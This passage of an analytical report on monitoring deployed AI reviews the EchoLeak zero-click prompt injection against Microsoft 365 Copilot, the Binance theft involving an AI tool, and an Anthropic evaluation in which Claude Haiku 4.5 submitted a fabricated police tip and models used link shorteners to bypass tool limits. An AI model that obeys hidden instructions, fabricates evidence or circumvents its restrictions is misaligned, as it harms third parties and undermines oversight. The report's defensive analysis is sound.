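Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. A flaw called EchoLeak let an attacker obtain some of that data by sending an employee a single email with hidden instructions. The employee didn't have to click on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May.

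*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes an attack that chained several bypasses to get past Copilot's existing defences, including Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier and its removal of links. As in Leong's tests, an attack that fools the classifier also does not trigger its alarm.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. That may well be true, but outsiders can hardly check it, because the classifier would not have recorded a successful attack. The case also doesn't show how long a real attacker would have gone unnoticed, since Aim Labs was looking for a flaw to report.

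Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, blames the vulnerability on the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. If Copilot had been unable to contact unapproved addresses, the data would have stayed inside the company even though the classifier had misjudged the email. Each blocked attempt could also have been logged, as with the policy checks in CaMeL.

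### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denies it. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's account of the campaign. It began in June, when an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool installed a tampered program. Binance's security team noticed an anomaly, replaced the computer and changed the passwords and keys. By then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who else worked on the digital wallets.

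In September a different engineer downloaded malware disguised as a job interview assignment. Binance's security software didn't recognise it, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*. On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers, one of which had permission to deploy software. Nine days later they used that permission to run the script that began the theft.

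The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the attackers then moved 233 million units of one cryptocurrency out of five wallets in four minutes. An internal alert about large transfers led Binance to investigate, but the last theft came nearly four hours after the first. Suspending withdrawals didn't stop all the transfers, and staff had to devise new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations while the theft continued. Rehearsing such procedures might have saved more money than a faster alarm.

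The theft is weak evidence about prompt injection or any other attack on a model. HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes that Binance didn't identify the AI tool involved or explain how the attackers used it. ITPro mentions a flaw in the tool, but Binance's phrase, "compromised internal AI tooling", could also describe access through a stolen login.

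The Binance incident is better evidence for the principle of least privilege. An AI tool that one engineer can use to reach two colleagues' computers probably has too many privileges. An alarm on unusual commands from the tool could have given Binance up to nine days' warning.

Binance also reported that it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If this attack was the only one it missed, it stopped 57 of 58 attacks, or 98%.

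### The false police tip

In an Anthropic evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

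The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Nobody had attacked the model, and there is no sign that its inputs or performance had drifted. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

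Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay unacceptable, although they hadn't noticed the tip themselves. The site had marked it as spam, so no detective saw it. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that the police found it in their records only after Anthropic's call. The spam filter limited the harm but didn't alert anyone that a company's AI was sending false evidence. The filter may have caught the tip by luck, since officials didn't explain why it went to spam.

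A stricter instruction might not have prevented the incident. Search Engine Journal describes another evaluation in which the same model was told to stop before the final submission but submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Several models also used link-shortening services to get around limits that Anthropic had placed on some of their web tools, partly to block injection attacks.

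These cases are evidence for enforcing the rule in software outside the model. If the browser had blocked form submissions, the model's misunderstanding wouldn't have mattered, and the blocked attempt could have appeared in a log on 18 July. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is safer, but tests on copies of websites may miss problems that appear only on real ones.

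### Why the four cases are not a sample

No drift test or detector of adversarial inputs gave the first signal in any of the four published accounts. This doesn't mean that such monitors don't work, because a company has little reason to publicise an attack it stopped at the first alarm. Binance detected the tampered program in June, for example, but this became public only because of the theft in October.

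All four cases also involve large companies, and in each case someone had a reason to publish. Claude's users were complaining online, and Aim Labs wanted credit for its research. If a port's classifier missed rifles for a year and nobody noticed, the failure would not appear in any collection of incidents.

Early accounts can be incomplete too. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, mentioned a laptop that attackers might have compromised, but no AI tool. The company mentioned the tool in its fuller account four days later. Anyone counting AI incidents that weekend would have missed this one.

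### What practitioners told NIST

Workshops can reach people whose failures never make the news. In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring AI after release, with an emphasis on generative AI. One was for 33 federal staff, another was for 26 invited outside experts, and the third, held with NIST's AI Consortium, drew 157 people. Rao and colleagues combined notes from the discussions with excerpts from 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the material by theme. Their headcounts don't quite agree, since they thank about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies but elsewhere give a total of over 250 participants.

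The participants raised more questions about drift than methods for dealing with it. One asked how to detect when a model becomes stale. Another asked how drift monitoring changes when operators act quickly on its results. A quick correction, as in the earlier example of a model that adapts by the evening, can remove the signal that the monitor relies on.

Many operators seem to lack the data they need to test for drift. Participants complained of a shortage of good datasets with correct answers, and one asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. Without a record of how well a system worked at the start, an operator can't measure a decline. Participants also wanted thresholds for how much performance can change before someone has to review it.

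Logs are often scattered because the parts of an AI system run on different machines. If the port's assistant and its cargo classifier ran on servers whose clocks differed by three minutes, an investigator might be unable to tell whether the assistant released a container before or after the classifier flagged it. The order of events is even harder to reconstruct for groups of agents. A paper that Rao and colleagues cite argues that communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same moment.

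One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. Others asked who has the authority to act on a finding, who must repair the damage, and whether to report strange model behaviour through the same channels as ordinary security flaws. ETSI's standard requires a tested incident plan, but such a plan is of limited use if nobody has decided who may switch the system off.

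Some of the obstacles are commercial or legal. Participants said that customers may be unwilling to pay for monitoring and that qualified staff are hard to hire. Detailed logs can also expose users' private information. During the faults of 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

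One participant asked how designers can build AI systems that allow for monitoring, which is close to an aim of the AI Action Plan. Rao and colleagues list this question among those still open. NIST's *New Report*, a summary for the public, invites comments on how the agency could support monitoring but does not recommend a method.

The workshops show which problems people raised, but not how common those problems are. Rao and colleagues don't report how many participants shared each complaint, and they worked from notes instead of recordings. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI, with some people in more than one group. Many participants may never have had to respond to an alarm. The workshops took place before any of the four incidents above became public.

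Security took up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop discussions, where participants talked relatively more about how people use the systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the human side of monitoring.

### Interviews and surveys on attacks and alarms

In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published interviews with model builders and security staff at 28 organisations. Twenty-five of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. The interviews took place before most companies used language models, so they are only a historical baseline for 2026.

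In a 2022 study, Shreya Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers about the daily operation of machine-learning systems in areas such as chatbots, self-driving cars and finance. Alarm fatigue was a recurring complaint. Engineers who monitored data quality got so many false alarms that they learned to ignore most of them, and one estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. A high share of false alarms is expected when failures are rare. Some teams kept an older or simpler model ready to replace a failing one, which limits the harm from a late alarm.

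Rao and colleagues use "alert fatigue" differently, to mean that users tire of requests for feedback. One workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. This is a problem for a company that relies on users to report faults, as Anthropic did in 2025. A rise in complaints can still be informative, but only if the company knows how many it gets in a normal week.

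In a paper published in 2024, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners to compare the attacks that researchers study with how companies use AI. All six types of attack they examined were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than real systems give them. Experiments with fully informed attackers may therefore exaggerate some risks, although Carlini and Wagner's attackers did almost as well after practising on a copy of the target.

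IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches provides one of the larger samples on the frequency of attacks. Of the 600 organisations it covered, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% didn't know whether they had had one. The figure for companies in general is probably lower, because IBM included only organisations that had already suffered a data breach of some kind.

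Surveys of practitioners record what people believe about their own systems, and they can count only the attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose two ports each suffer ten attacks in a year. The first keeps good logs and reports eight attacks, while the second keeps no logs and reports none. Both answer honestly, but the second port looks safer in the survey.
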